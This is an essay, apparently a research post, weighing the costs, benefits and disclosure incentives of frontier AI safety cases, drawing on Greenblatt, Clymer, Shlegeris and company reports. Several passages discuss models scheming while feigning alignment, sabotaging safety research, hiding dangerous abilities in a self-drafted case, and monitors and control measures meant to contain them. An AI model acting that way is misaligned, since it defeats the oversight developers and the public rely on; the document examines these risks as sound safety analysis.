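Of the factors that affect the cost of safety cases in other industries, the lifetime of the system is the least comparable to frontier AI. An oil platform or nuclear plant can run for decades under one case, with periodic reviews, and a US reactor design certification is valid for 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale makes history with SMR design application*. Suppose a safety case takes 15 person-months, as in the earlier example. If it lasts five years, that is 3 person-months of work a year. If the company replaces its model every two months and has to start again each time, it is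 90. Reusing earlier work would reduce that considerably, but a developer still can't judge whether safety cases are affordable from the price of a single case in the North Sea. Even NuScale had moved on to a more powerful version of its reactor by the time the NRC certified the original design in 2023, and it needed a separate approval for the new one.

Offshore engineers can base their risk estimates on records of leaks and fires, and on equations for how gas burns. An AI developer estimating the chance of a model causing a catastrophe has nothing comparable, so it could spend as much as an oil company on its risk assessment and get a much less reliable estimate.

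Self-driving cars are the closest comparison to frontier AI, because their software changes often and their developers had to invent their safety arguments as they went. But Waymo can publish a crash rate from millions of miles of driving, because ordinary crashes are frequent and mostly survivable. An AI developer can count jailbreaks and minor incidents too, but it can't wait for enough catastrophes to calculate how often they happen.

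## Whether the same effort would do more good in other safety work

Even if safety cases help, the people who write them could be doing other safety work. Whether a developer should want safety cases therefore depends on what it has to give up to produce them, and for the largest developers in 2026, money is the smallest part of that.

### Wages, delay and expert time

In the earlier example, a company needed six full-time staff to write four safety cases a year without publishing them. At an assumed $1 million per person per year, they would cost $6 million a year. In a May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic said its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026). Run-rate revenue is a projection of annual revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The six staff would cost about 0.013% of that $47 billion.

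Anthropic has grown a lot since then. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives an annual run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. The September figure is close to actual sales, though run rates can overstate them. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which works out to about $68 billion a year.

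Now suppose that a new model adds 5% to revenue, and that its safety case delays the release by a week:

| | Run rate of $47 billion | Run rate of $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Six people for a year, as a share of revenue | 0.013% | 0.007% |
| Revenue postponed or lost in one week | $45 million | $78 million |
| Delay that costs as much as the six people | 22 hours | 13 hours |

The 5% is an assumption, and the sum counts revenue, not profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Many customers would buy a week later instead. But even if the company lost only a tenth of the $78 million, the week would still cost more than the six people do in a year.

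A company can avoid most of this delay by writing the case while it develops the model. The release then waits only if the last test or the last signature comes late. If each of four cases had a one-in-ten chance of holding up a release for a week, the expected cost would be $31 million a year, about five times the wages. (A delay because the authors found a dangerous flaw is another matter, since finding flaws is what the case is for.)

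Expert time is harder to price. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It added roughly 3,300 people in that year, so it could hire six more. But new employees don't know how the company trained its models or what its monitors tend to miss, and the people who do know are already busy.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company's filing for its stock market listing also gives yearly revenue per employee as more than $6.6 million. At that rate, a year of six people's time would be worth about $40 million. I would not put much weight on this as a price, because the revenue figure is an average over everyone from researchers to sales staff, and moving six researchers to safety cases wouldn't reduce revenue by anything like $40 million.

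The number of employees who can write or review a good safety case matters more. If a developer had thirty, six full-time jobs would take up a fifth of their combined working time. No developer has said how many such employees it has.

### What companies spend on other safety measures

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one of the few published figures for the resources needed to run a safeguard. It puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing a model uses when it runs) being monitored. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators that use more compute.

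The 20% overhead applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, and the company doesn't say how much it monitors. If the monitored computing costs $30 million a year, the overhead is $6 million, the same as the cost of the six people. If it costs $1 billion, the overhead is $200 million. For comparison, Anthropic has $70.7 billion of spending commitments due in the twelve months after September, and nearly all its commitments are for computing and infrastructure.

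Monitoring also uses expert time. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Some of these people could presumably write or review a safety case.

The most expensive measures were probably the pauses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. For a company with Anthropic's October revenue, a two-week delay to the model in the example would cost about $156 million. But a pause in training doesn't necessarily delay the release by the same amount, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs and customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training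 for two weeks* (2026). Outside experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That investigation may therefore have cost at least as much as the six people do in a year.

Anthropic has reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is 25 times the staff in the example. However, many of those engineers probably couldn't write a safety case, and some of the reliability work would have been worth doing for commercial reasons alone.

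Safety cases cost little compared with these measures, but that doesn't make them a good use of time, because a document can't stop an attack in progress the way monitoring can. The best argument for spending something on safety cases is that somebody has to work out whether the expensive safeguards work. If a company spends $200 million a year on monitoring, employing six people to check the argument that it works adds 3% to the cost.

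### Clymer's ranking

Clymer thinks ordinary alignment or control research at a company like Anthropic would be more useful than writing safety cases. Alignment research tries to make models behave as intended, and control research tries to limit the harm they can do if they don't behave as intended. He recommends that people who don't do technical work focus on communications and raising awareness.

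Clymer was answering a question about how one person should spend their time, not how a company should divide its staff. A company with 200 safety researchers and no safety case might gain a lot from moving six of them to write one, even if the average researcher does more good in other safety research. Clymer also advised anyone who wants to work on safety cases to join an AI company and help write them, so he evidently thinks the work has some value.

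A simple comparison shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance that writing a case exposes a flaw that the company would otherwise have missed and now fixes. Let *g* be the share of the total risk that the fix removes, and *r* the share that the same people would have removed by doing research. Ignoring other benefits, the case is the better use of their time if

$$p \times g > r$$

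If fixing a flaw removes 10% of the risk and a year of research by the same people removes 1%, writing the safety case does more good only if it has more than a 10% chance of finding such a flaw. Both risk reductions and the chance of finding a flaw are guesses, and they differ between companies. A team that has never written down its argument probably has a much higher chance of finding one than a team writing its fifth report.

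The outside reviews suggest that *p* is not tiny. METR found gaps in each of the Anthropic reports it reviewed, but most were gaps in reasoning and evidence, and finding those doesn't make a model safer until somebody acts on them. The missing bioweapon filters that Anthropic disclosed in August were a flaw in the safeguards themselves, but it isn't clear whether the report led anyone to find it.

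Clymer gives the best example of how writing a safety case can help research. Thinking about safety cases led him to worry about failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. Suppose a model turns against its users in one conversation in a million. Evaluators who run 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing this happen, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. Clymer particularly fears that if some argument turned a model against people, the model could repeat the argument to its other copies until all of them were hostile.

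He proposes solving the problem with a varied group of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. He says he wouldn't be thinking about this if he hadn't considered how to make a comprehensive safety case. One researcher's account of his own thinking is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company shouldn't count safety cases and research as entirely separate. The research team may learn what to work on by spending a few weeks sketching the argument, and most of that benefit comes long before anyone has a polished document.

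### Greenblatt's doubts about high assurance

Greenblatt's objection is more fundamental. He doubts that companies could make a strong enough safety case when it matters most, or that they would stop if they couldn't. He defines a high-assurance case as one showing that the chance of an existential catastrophe, over the company's whole lifetime, is below about 0.25%. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He made this estimate when Anthropic's October 2024 policy was the latest version.

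One obstacle is security. Greenblatt thinks the weights of such a model would need protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doesn't expect any company to achieve that in four years, at least without crippling its own productivity.

The other obstacle is scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while it pursues other goals. If the evidence turns out as well as anyone could reasonably hope, which Greenblatt considers about 15% likely, he might put the chance of scheming at 3%. The company would then have to reduce the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. It could try to show that its restrictions would contain a scheming model, but he thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction by this method is infeasible. A tenfold reduction would still leave the risk at 0.3%, which is too high.

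Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that they would add six years' worth of research, but five of those years come from systems that are already very powerful. The company would first need good reason to believe that those systems weren't sabotaging the research, which is much the same problem that a safety case has to address.

Clymer is more optimistic about the distant goal. He thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system is safe by using each trusted model to help build and check the next. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because 90% confidence leaves a 10% chance of being wrong, which is 40 times Greenblatt's limit, and Clymer doesn't expect high assurance against extinction within five years either.

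Greenblatt argues that a company that failed to make its safety case would carry on anyway. He thinks a pause long enough to fix the problem would last many years and end the company's chances of staying at the frontier. Its leaders would also tell themselves that a more reckless competitor would take their place, reasoning he thinks is often correct for companies notably more responsible than the rest. He doubts that companies would stop even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year.

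In 2026 OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release, which is some evidence that companies will accept delays that cost far more than any document. But those delays lasted weeks or months, and Greenblatt had predicted that companies would accept small delays. Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer stop for a year because it couldn't make a safety case. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, had read the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI.

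If Greenblatt is right, safety cases are a poor way to prevent the worst outcomes. They could still be useful for today's models and narrower risks, where the company can make a convincing case and fix the problems it finds. Greenblatt accepts that a company might reasonably use safety cases to direct its own safety work. But he thinks that if development will go ahead anyway, it is often better to estimate the risk than to try to prove it is small.

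### Whether writing a case biases the writer

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt writes that he expects employees who write safety cases to look less hard for evidence of danger. He thinks this because they know what the conclusion has to be, know that their employer will probably release the model whatever they write, and feel pressure to make the company look good. He also worries about tests that would count in favour of safety if the model passed but would change nothing if it failed.

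The fear is reasonable, because the Nimrod's safety case went wrong in roughly this way. But no experiment seems to have measured the effect in AI companies. Someone could run one by giving two groups of researchers the same evidence, asking one for a safety case and the other for a balanced assessment of the risk, and comparing how many known problems each reports.

Greenblatt himself sets out a good argument on the other side. Companies control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for anything that makes them look bad. A company therefore gains by knowing as little as possible if critics have to prove that its model is dangerous, but the same ignorance counts against it if it has to prove that the model is safe. A company's failure to show that its model is safe also sounds like a reason to stop, whereas a lack of proof that the model is dangerous sounds like permission to continue.

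Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases. He also doesn't think the public would take strong action on hearing that a safety case was poorly done. That is a prediction about politics that could change after a serious accident.

The benefits that supporters claim for safety cases depend on how the company prepares and shares them. An explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, which a list of test results doesn't. METR, for example, could point to a particular claim about Opus 4.6 and explain why the evidence for it was weak. A case that only its authors and their managers read lacks the protection against bias that outside criticism provides. Greenblatt suggests a sensible compromise, in which the company might write a safety case, include it in a broader risk report, and let others criticize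 it there. The company should also say when it can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

### Shlegeris on costly measures

Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, where Greenblatt also works, so their agreement counts for less than two independent opinions would. Shlegeris thinks safety researchers focus far too much on futures in which companies are willing to adopt expensive and inconvenient measures. He thinks this happens partly because employees avoid saying how little delay their company would tolerate, since that would make it look reckless. Outsiders, meanwhile, keep asking for a lot because they hope to get at least a little and don't want to make cheap measures seem acceptable. As a result, people discuss safety cases more than the chance of seeing good ones would justify.

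Going by the wage calculation, a document that takes six people a year to write is cheap, but a rule that the company may not release its model until the document convinces a sceptic could be extremely expensive. Shlegeris's criticism therefore seems strong against research plans that assume companies will accept such a rule, but much weaker against writing the argument down.

He also objects to the comparison with safety engineering. An aircraft has a huge number of parts that engineers can understand and test separately, and the difficulty is managing them all. An AI system may consist of one model that nobody understands, plus some tools, and the danger comes from a model or user actively trying to get round the safeguards. Preventing this is more like guarding against a dishonest employee than preventing metal fatigue. This difference should make developers suspicious of templates borrowed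 from aviation. It is less clear that it counts against structured arguments, since a developer also needs to explain why its defences against a dishonest model would hold, and it is useful to find out if it can't.

### Risk reports and other cheaper forms

A risk report saves the company from having to prove that its model is safe. In Greenblatt's version, it brings together all the important evidence about current and near-future risk, including:

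- incidents, such as misaligned behaviour and security breaches
- how well the company kept its safety commitments
- interviews with employees about the risks they see
- risks that the company doesn't have enough evidence to rule out

The report doesn't have to estimate the overall level of risk. This removes some of the hardest work, such as showing that nobody could have got better performance out of the model. A company with weak evidence can still publish the report and state that its evidence is weak.

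A good risk report may still be expensive. Greenblatt wants independent outsiders to review the evidence and every redaction, and ideally to write the report from inside the company. He concedes that this would be "somewhat expensive and complex". If a report takes two person-months less to write than a safety case but two more to review, the labour formula gives the same total for both.

He therefore suggests that companies start with pilots in which they can prevent wider release of the outside reviewers' findings. They could promise to do the full version later, for example once AI makes research on AI algorithms about 1.5 times faster or can do some entry-level technical jobs. He wants the practice to start well before anyone depends on the results.

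The larger saving comes from timing. According to a comment on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, safety cases will probably be tied to new releases, while risk reports need not be. If a company replaces twelve cases a year with two reports that each take three times as much work as a case, the total falls from 192 person-months to 102, using the earlier values. Releases also don't have to wait for a report, which matters more than the saved wages if a week's delay costs tens of millions of dollars. But a report can come out after the decision it should have informed, unless the company also analyses much stronger models separately, as Anthropic must.

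Periodic reports can also get longer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic's first report under the new policy was 104 pages long. The August report was almost 80% longer. He would add a section on "Risks Not Considered", explaining why the company left out risks that other developers include. He thinks a sentence or two would be enough for some of them. That seems worth the extra length, because a reader of a long report can easily forget to ask what is missing from it.

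Shared templates save less labour, but a company can publish them without revealing much about its own models. However, a team may fill in a template without thinking about whether it fits. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers share lessons from writing safety cases, and a few pages on what went wrong in the first attempt could save another company weeks.

### Drafting by AI

AI could do much of the writing. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. But a safety argument is harder to delegate than code, because nobody can run it to see whether it works.

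The possible saving is also limited, because writing is only a third of the labour in the example. If AI reduced the writing from six person-months per case to two, the yearly total would fall from 72 person-months to 56.

The experiments so far provide little evidence about how well language models can draft a full safety case for a frontier model. Barrett and colleagues used language models to estimate confidence, and Lee and colleagues automated updates to a safety case for a narrower system, so neither tested this. No frontier developer appears to have published an error rate for safety arguments that its models drafted. The closest practical evidence is discouraging, because the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident did unreliable work.

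Suppose an AI draft contains 300 factual statements, and 3% of them, or nine, are wrong. A specialist who spends ten minutes on each statement can check them all in 50 hours, or about a third of a person-month, and will probably catch most of the errors. The check is worthwhile if the draft saved several person-months. But the specialist won't find an argument that the draft left out, because there is no statement to check. METR complained about this kind of omission when it said that Anthropic had overlooked the effects of partly automated research.

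A developer could test its own drafting system fairly cheaply. It could take a finished case, remove a known defeater, change a few numbers and overstate what one test covered, then compare how many of these changes the AI and a human reviewer each find. It could also give the AI Anthropic's original Opus 4.6 report and count how many of the eight significant issues in METR's review it finds, provided that the review wasn't in its training data.

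Until someone publishes such results, it makes sense to limit AI to work that people can check quickly. It can collect test results, compare numbers between documents, find claims that lack evidence and rewrite internal terms for outsiders. It might well have flagged that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It can also suggest objections, since a reviewer can reject a bad one in a few minutes.

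Experts still have to choose the threat scenarios, judge whether the tests resemble real attacks, and decide what to redact. If the model that drafts the case is also its subject, or a close relative of it, a deceptive model could use the draft to hide a dangerous ability, and even an honest one may share the blind spots of the system it describes. According to The Standard, Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that it is considering a rule that people must review decisions in some of its research and development processes. Approving a safety case would be an obvious decision to include.

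## When a company gains by publishing

A frontier developer can easily afford the labour of publishing its safety cases, but it has little reason to publish them unless it gains something. Economists have studied the same choice for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. Their best-known result is that nearly every seller should voluntarily disclose what it knows. Frontier developers don't do this with safety cases, so at least one of the result's assumptions must be false for them.

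### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose five schools walk their pupils to the library, and an inspector has given each a different safety score from 1 to 5. Parents know about the inspection but not the results. A school can post its score or keep quiet, but it can't post a false one. If every school keeps quiet, parents assume each is a 3, so the school with a 5 posts its score. The silent schools now average 2.5, so the school with a 4 does better by posting too. The schools with a 3 and a 2 follow for the same reason. Only the school with a 1 stays quiet, and parents can work out its score from its silence.

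In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached much the same conclusion that year in a paper on warranties.

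A salesman who is neither honest nor public-spirited still discloses, because the buyer would otherwise think even worse of the product.

### What a cost of disclosure changes

Publishing a safety case costs more than posting a score, which is almost free. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better a company's news has to be before the company discloses it (summarised in Richarson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

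A simple model shows when a company gains by publishing. Suppose the quality of companies' safety work, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each company knows its own *x*, but readers learn it only if the company publishes. Readers reward a company with *V* times the quality they believe it has, so *V* is the difference in profit between the best and worst possible reputations for safety. Publishing costs the company *c*.

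A company that publishes gets *Vx − c*. A silent company gets *V* times the average quality of all the silent companies. If every company below some threshold *t* stays silent, that average is *t*/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

$$Vt - c = V\frac{t}{2} \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{2c}{V}$$

If *c* is 0.1*V*, the lowest 20% of companies stay silent. If it is 0.3*V*, the lowest 60% do. At 0.5*V* no company publishes, because even a perfect company can gain only 0.5*V* by showing that it is better than average.

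The process starts as it did with the schools. When *c* is 0.1*V* and everyone is silent, readers assume a quality of 0.5, so only companies above 0.6 publish. The average quality of the silent companies then falls to 0.3, so those above 0.4 publish too. The cut-off continues to fall, to 0.3, then 0.25 and so on, but never below 0.2, because companies below that point would gain less from publishing than it costs them.

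The threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to reward. If readers care half as much about safety, *V* halves and the threshold doubles, so a cost that used to keep 20% of companies from publishing now keeps 40% from publishing.

The earlier cost guesses suggest how large the reward would need to be. They were about $1 million in labour and $2 million in expected legal costs for four published cases. With *c* at $3 million a year, no company publishes unless *V* is above $6 million, and 80% publish if *V* is $30 million. That $30 million is about 0.04% of Anthropic's October revenue run rate of $81 billion. *V* has to be profit, so the extra sales would need to be larger, but a very small response from customers would still be enough.

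Few companies publish anything close to a safety case. If the model is roughly right, either the reward must be tiny or the real cost must be far above $3 million. A single trade secret could be worth that much. Or the model may be wrong about how readers react to silence.

In the model, companies also seem to have little reason to agree that everyone should publish. If readers judge correctly on average, the average company receives *V*/2 whether or not anyone publishes, so publishing only moves the reward from worse companies to better ones. When *c* is 0.1*V* and 80% of companies publish, publishing costs the average company 0.08*V*, so companies as a group would make more money if none of them published.

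The company's calculation doesn't include benefits to rivals or the public. Suppose *c* is 0.3*V* and each published case is worth 0.9*V* to other developers and the public. The benefit to society of each publication would then be at least three times its cost, yet 60% of companies would not publish. Some might even count the benefit to rivals as a reason against publishing.

### Whether outsiders can check and compare safety cases

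Milgrom's salesman can't lie, because the buyer can try the product, but nobody can quickly demonstrate that a model won't sabotage its developer's research. Outsiders can rerun some capability tests on a released model, but they have to take the company's word for how it trained the model and what its monitors miss. Laws against misleading statements help with plain facts, such as whether a filter was running, but much less with a judgement that the risk is "very low".

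A company may not know how favorable its own safety evidence is. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

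Companies have less reason to publish when their evidence is vague. Richarson describes a 1990 result of Verrecchia's in which companies with less precise information disclose less, because withholding it harms them less. The simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose readers give a published case half weight, and give the other half to the assumption that the company is no better than the average silent one. The threshold then rises from 2*c*/*V* to 4*c*/*V*. With *c* at 0.1*V*, 40% of companies stay silent instead of 20%. An outside reviewer who makes the case more believable therefore gives the company more reason to publish, provided the review doesn't add too much to the cost.

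Readers also have to know when something is missing. When buyers can't tell, Milgrom's salesman reports his most favourable data and withholds the rest. A safety case that reports 12 tests doesn't reveal whether the company ran 12 or 20. A blacked-out paragraph is better in this respect, because it at least shows that the company removed something.

A company that publishes nothing leaves even more room for doubt. It may have a weak case, a strong case full of trade secrets, or no case at all. As long as the innocent explanations are plausible, a reader shouldn't assume the worst. This gives a company another reason to avoid tests that might turn out badly, because if it doesn't run them, it has no results to withhold.

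Comparing companies' safety cases is probably harder still. Parents can compare a 3 with a 4 because the same inspector gave both scores. AI companies each choose which threats to assess, which tests to run and which words to use for risk, so one company's "low" may describe a safer system than another's "very low".

It may be unclear whether a disclosure is good or bad news. Milgrom defines good news as information that is more likely to appear the better the product is, so it raises the buyer's opinion whatever he believed before. Suppose that 80% of careless companies have a certain fault in their safeguards, but only 10% of those find and report it. Only 20% of careful companies have the fault, but 90% of those find and report it. A careless company then has an 8% chance of publishing the fault, and a careful one has an 18% chance. A reader who thought a company was equally likely to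 be careful or careless should, after reading about the fault, put the chance that it is careful at 69%.

These numbers are made up, and different ones would reverse the result. But they show why the reaction to Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters is hard to judge. The disclosure showed both that a safeguard had been off for almost a year and that the company was willing to say so. Readers who know little about how hard other companies look for such faults may punish the company that reports them.

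### Whether readers treat silence as bad news

The argument depends on readers being sceptical about what a company withholds. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this kind of scepticism in laboratory experiments. In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback.

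Senders who expected trusting receivers withheld more, and on average the senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately. If this carries over to companies, a company that keeps quiet because it thinks nobody will hold its silence against it may well be right.

The simple model can include trusting readers. Suppose that a share *n* of the reward comes from people who think a silent company is average, with a quality of 0.5, while everyone else is properly sceptical. The threshold becomes

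$$t = \frac{2c/V + n}{1 + n}$$

and the share of companies that stay silent is:

| Cost of publishing | All readers sceptical | Half of them sceptical | None of them sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.1*V* | 20% | 47% | 60% |
| 0.3*V* | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5*V* | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When half the readers are sceptical, a third of companies stay silent even if publishing is free. Cheaper templates and faster redaction can't get those companies to publish.

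Professionals who read company documents for a living, such as those at pension funds and banks, are probably more suspicious than laboratory players. But an experimenter can tell players what the sender was hiding and let them try again, while readers of safety documents seldom find out what a silent company left out. They may learn it from a breach or a leak, but by then several newer models may have come out, and the worst outcomes are too rare to learn from in this way.

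If companies expect a law or the threat of a lawsuit to force them to reveal serious problems, readers can reasonably take a company's silence as a sign that it has none. OpenAI's promise to report misaligned behaviour could have this effect. The more reliably the company reports incidents, the more reassuring a month without reports becomes, and the less it gains from publishing an argument that all is well.

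### Customers, investors and insurers

A company can show a safety case in confidence to many of the people who might reward it, so *V* should include only the extra reward for making the case public. That extra reward has to come mostly from people who are too numerous or too distant to be shown the case privately.

A bank that wants a model to handle payments can ask for the safety case under a confidentiality agreement, and refuse to sign a contract without it. A small business lacks that bargaining power and would depend on the public version. Customers would probably also care much more about some chapters than others. They have a direct interest in the argument that the model won't sabotage its user's code, but the argument about biological weapons mostly concerns people who aren't customers.

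In the dollar example, a few large contracts a year could supply the whole $30 million. A developer's sales staff should know how often buyers ask for its safety documents, and whether a public version ever decided a sale. Even a rough count would give a better estimate of *V* than any model can.

In Milgrom's model of a securities market, announcing good news about a share's future returns always raises its price. A convincing safety case could be such news if it made lawsuits or a forced halt to sales less likely. But investors may also read it as a sign of future delays, since a company that takes its own argument seriously has to stop when the argument fails.

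A little evidence comes from the weeks before the autumn's share listings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, describes how the companies reacted when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly and called for a pause. According to the report, they saw an opportunity to highlight their safety efforts and present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. If so, executives apparently believed that investors would value a reputation for caution.

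That belief could be mistaken, and it concerns reputation in general rather than safety cases in particular. An essay or a speech to the United Nations costs much less than a safety case and reveals no secrets. If investors would reward a speech as much as a safety case, publishing the safety case adds nothing to *V*. Anthropic's risk reports evidently didn't prevent a record listing in November, but one company's listing can't show whether the reports helped.

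Insurers have reason to read safety cases because they lose money when a system they insure causes damage. But they negotiate in private, so an insurer can demand the full version, send its own experts and charge more if the company refuses. This rewards the company for making the case and showing it to the insurer, but not for publishing it. Insurers also care less about the very worst outcomes than the public does, because a policy that pays at most $500 million costs the insurer the same whether a disaster does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage.

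### Staff, recruits and safety ratings

Current employees don't need a public version if the company lets them read the internal one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance. Potential recruits can't read those reports, so publication may matter more to them.

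Safety commitments seem to matter to recruits. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, some people complained that others had relied on the promise, even in choosing their careers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what and who had acted on it. Recruits may also care about a promise to pause without wanting to read a 186-page report.

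But the possible reward is large compared with the labour. If publishing four cases attracts one specialist who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, that person's work would make up for the labour of publishing within a year. The company would also gain someone willing to read safety cases, and such people seem to be scarce.

Published ratings could help customers and journalists compare companies without reading hundreds of pages, much as the inspector's score made the schools easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. A rater can also lower a company's grade for not publishing, which helps because many readers aren't sceptical enough of a company's silence.

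But a grade raises *V* only if somebody acts on it, for instance by moving a contract or turning down a job. A company can also earn credit with a weak safety case if the rater only checks that one exists. Judging the argument takes experts with enough time and access, and METR took more than two months to review single chapters.

### Why Anthropic promised to publish anyway

Anthropic promised regular reports before it knew what they would contain, rather than publishing only when it had good news. In the simple model, a company has no reason to do this. If *c* is 0.1*V*, a company that makes such a promise has to publish even when its quality is in the lowest 20%, which costs it an extra 0.02*V* on average and brings no extra reward. Anthropic must therefore have expected benefits that the model leaves out.

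One benefit is internal. Anthropic calls its policy a "forcing function" because treating safeguards as launch requirements made their importance clear to a large and growing staff. Its example is the classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something much like the policy. The classifiers required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, from the engineers who run the models to the people who handle customers' complaints about wrongly blocked requests. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

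Publication seems to have added to this effect. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on those safeguards, which it now describes as an early version of a risk report. The company found it useful both for its own understanding and for informing the public. Collecting the information in one place showed the team, which included Karnofsky, where the biggest weaknesses were and which parts of the argument mattered most. Afterwards, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. An internal memo could do some of this, but people are less likely to forget an explanation they owe to people outside the company.

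Let *b* be the value of these internal benefits. It reduces the net cost of publishing, so the threshold becomes

$$t = \frac{2(c - b)}{V}$$

If *c* is 0.3*V*, raising *b* from zero to 0.2*V* cuts the share of silent companies from 60% to 20%. If *b* is at least as large as *c*, a company gains by publishing even if no customer or investor reads the report. Karnofsky's account suggests that *b* is above zero at Anthropic, but he has an interest in defending a policy he helped write, and nobody has tried to measure *b*.

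Anthropic also wanted to influence other companies and governments. It had hoped its original policy would start a "race to the top", in which competitors would adopt similar policies that would then shape the law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic hopes its risk reports will lead to better policy by publicizing the gaps between its own measures and those it thinks the whole industry should take. In effect, it counts some of the public benefit when deciding whether to publish. Karnofsky adds that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do.

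So far competitors have copied the frameworks far more readily than the reports. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. In November, Anthropic's reports were still the closest thing to a public safety case. The threshold model would predict this, because a company loses little by publishing a framework, which only states its policy, while a report shows how well the policy works.

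The timing of the promise suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that Anthropic wanted to replace a promise that might have become extremely expensive with one it could certainly afford. Version 3.0 both introduced regular risk reports and removed the implied promise to pause, and Williams and Freund describe the reports as partly compensating for the loss. A pause could cost Anthropic far more than any report, as the earlier example of a one-week delay showed.

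Anthropic's main defence is that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its influence on safety. It also argues that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards on its own. Karnofsky thinks the old rules also made honest assessment harder, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have severe consequences for the company. A risk report has no such automatic consequences, so its authors can describe the risk as they see it.

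This is a good reason to expect more candid reports, but it also makes them easier to ignore. Williams and Freund point out that a company that reports an unacceptably high risk, and still justifies releasing the model, won't cause the same reaction as one that pauses. Even so, their view of the new policy, rather negative at first, improved as they studied it. They came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would probably not have followed. They particularly value the reports' coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally.

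The two main worries about publication are that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that other companies may treat the change to its policy as permission to weaken their promises without publishing anything in return. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text guarantees a good report. He hopes other companies will feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports, which assumes that enough readers can tell a good report from a bad one.

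### The suspicion of commercial motives

Some outsiders think that AI companies' talk about safety mainly serves the companies themselves. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The Associated Press said the companies and their investors stood to gain from the American midterm elections and the share listings.

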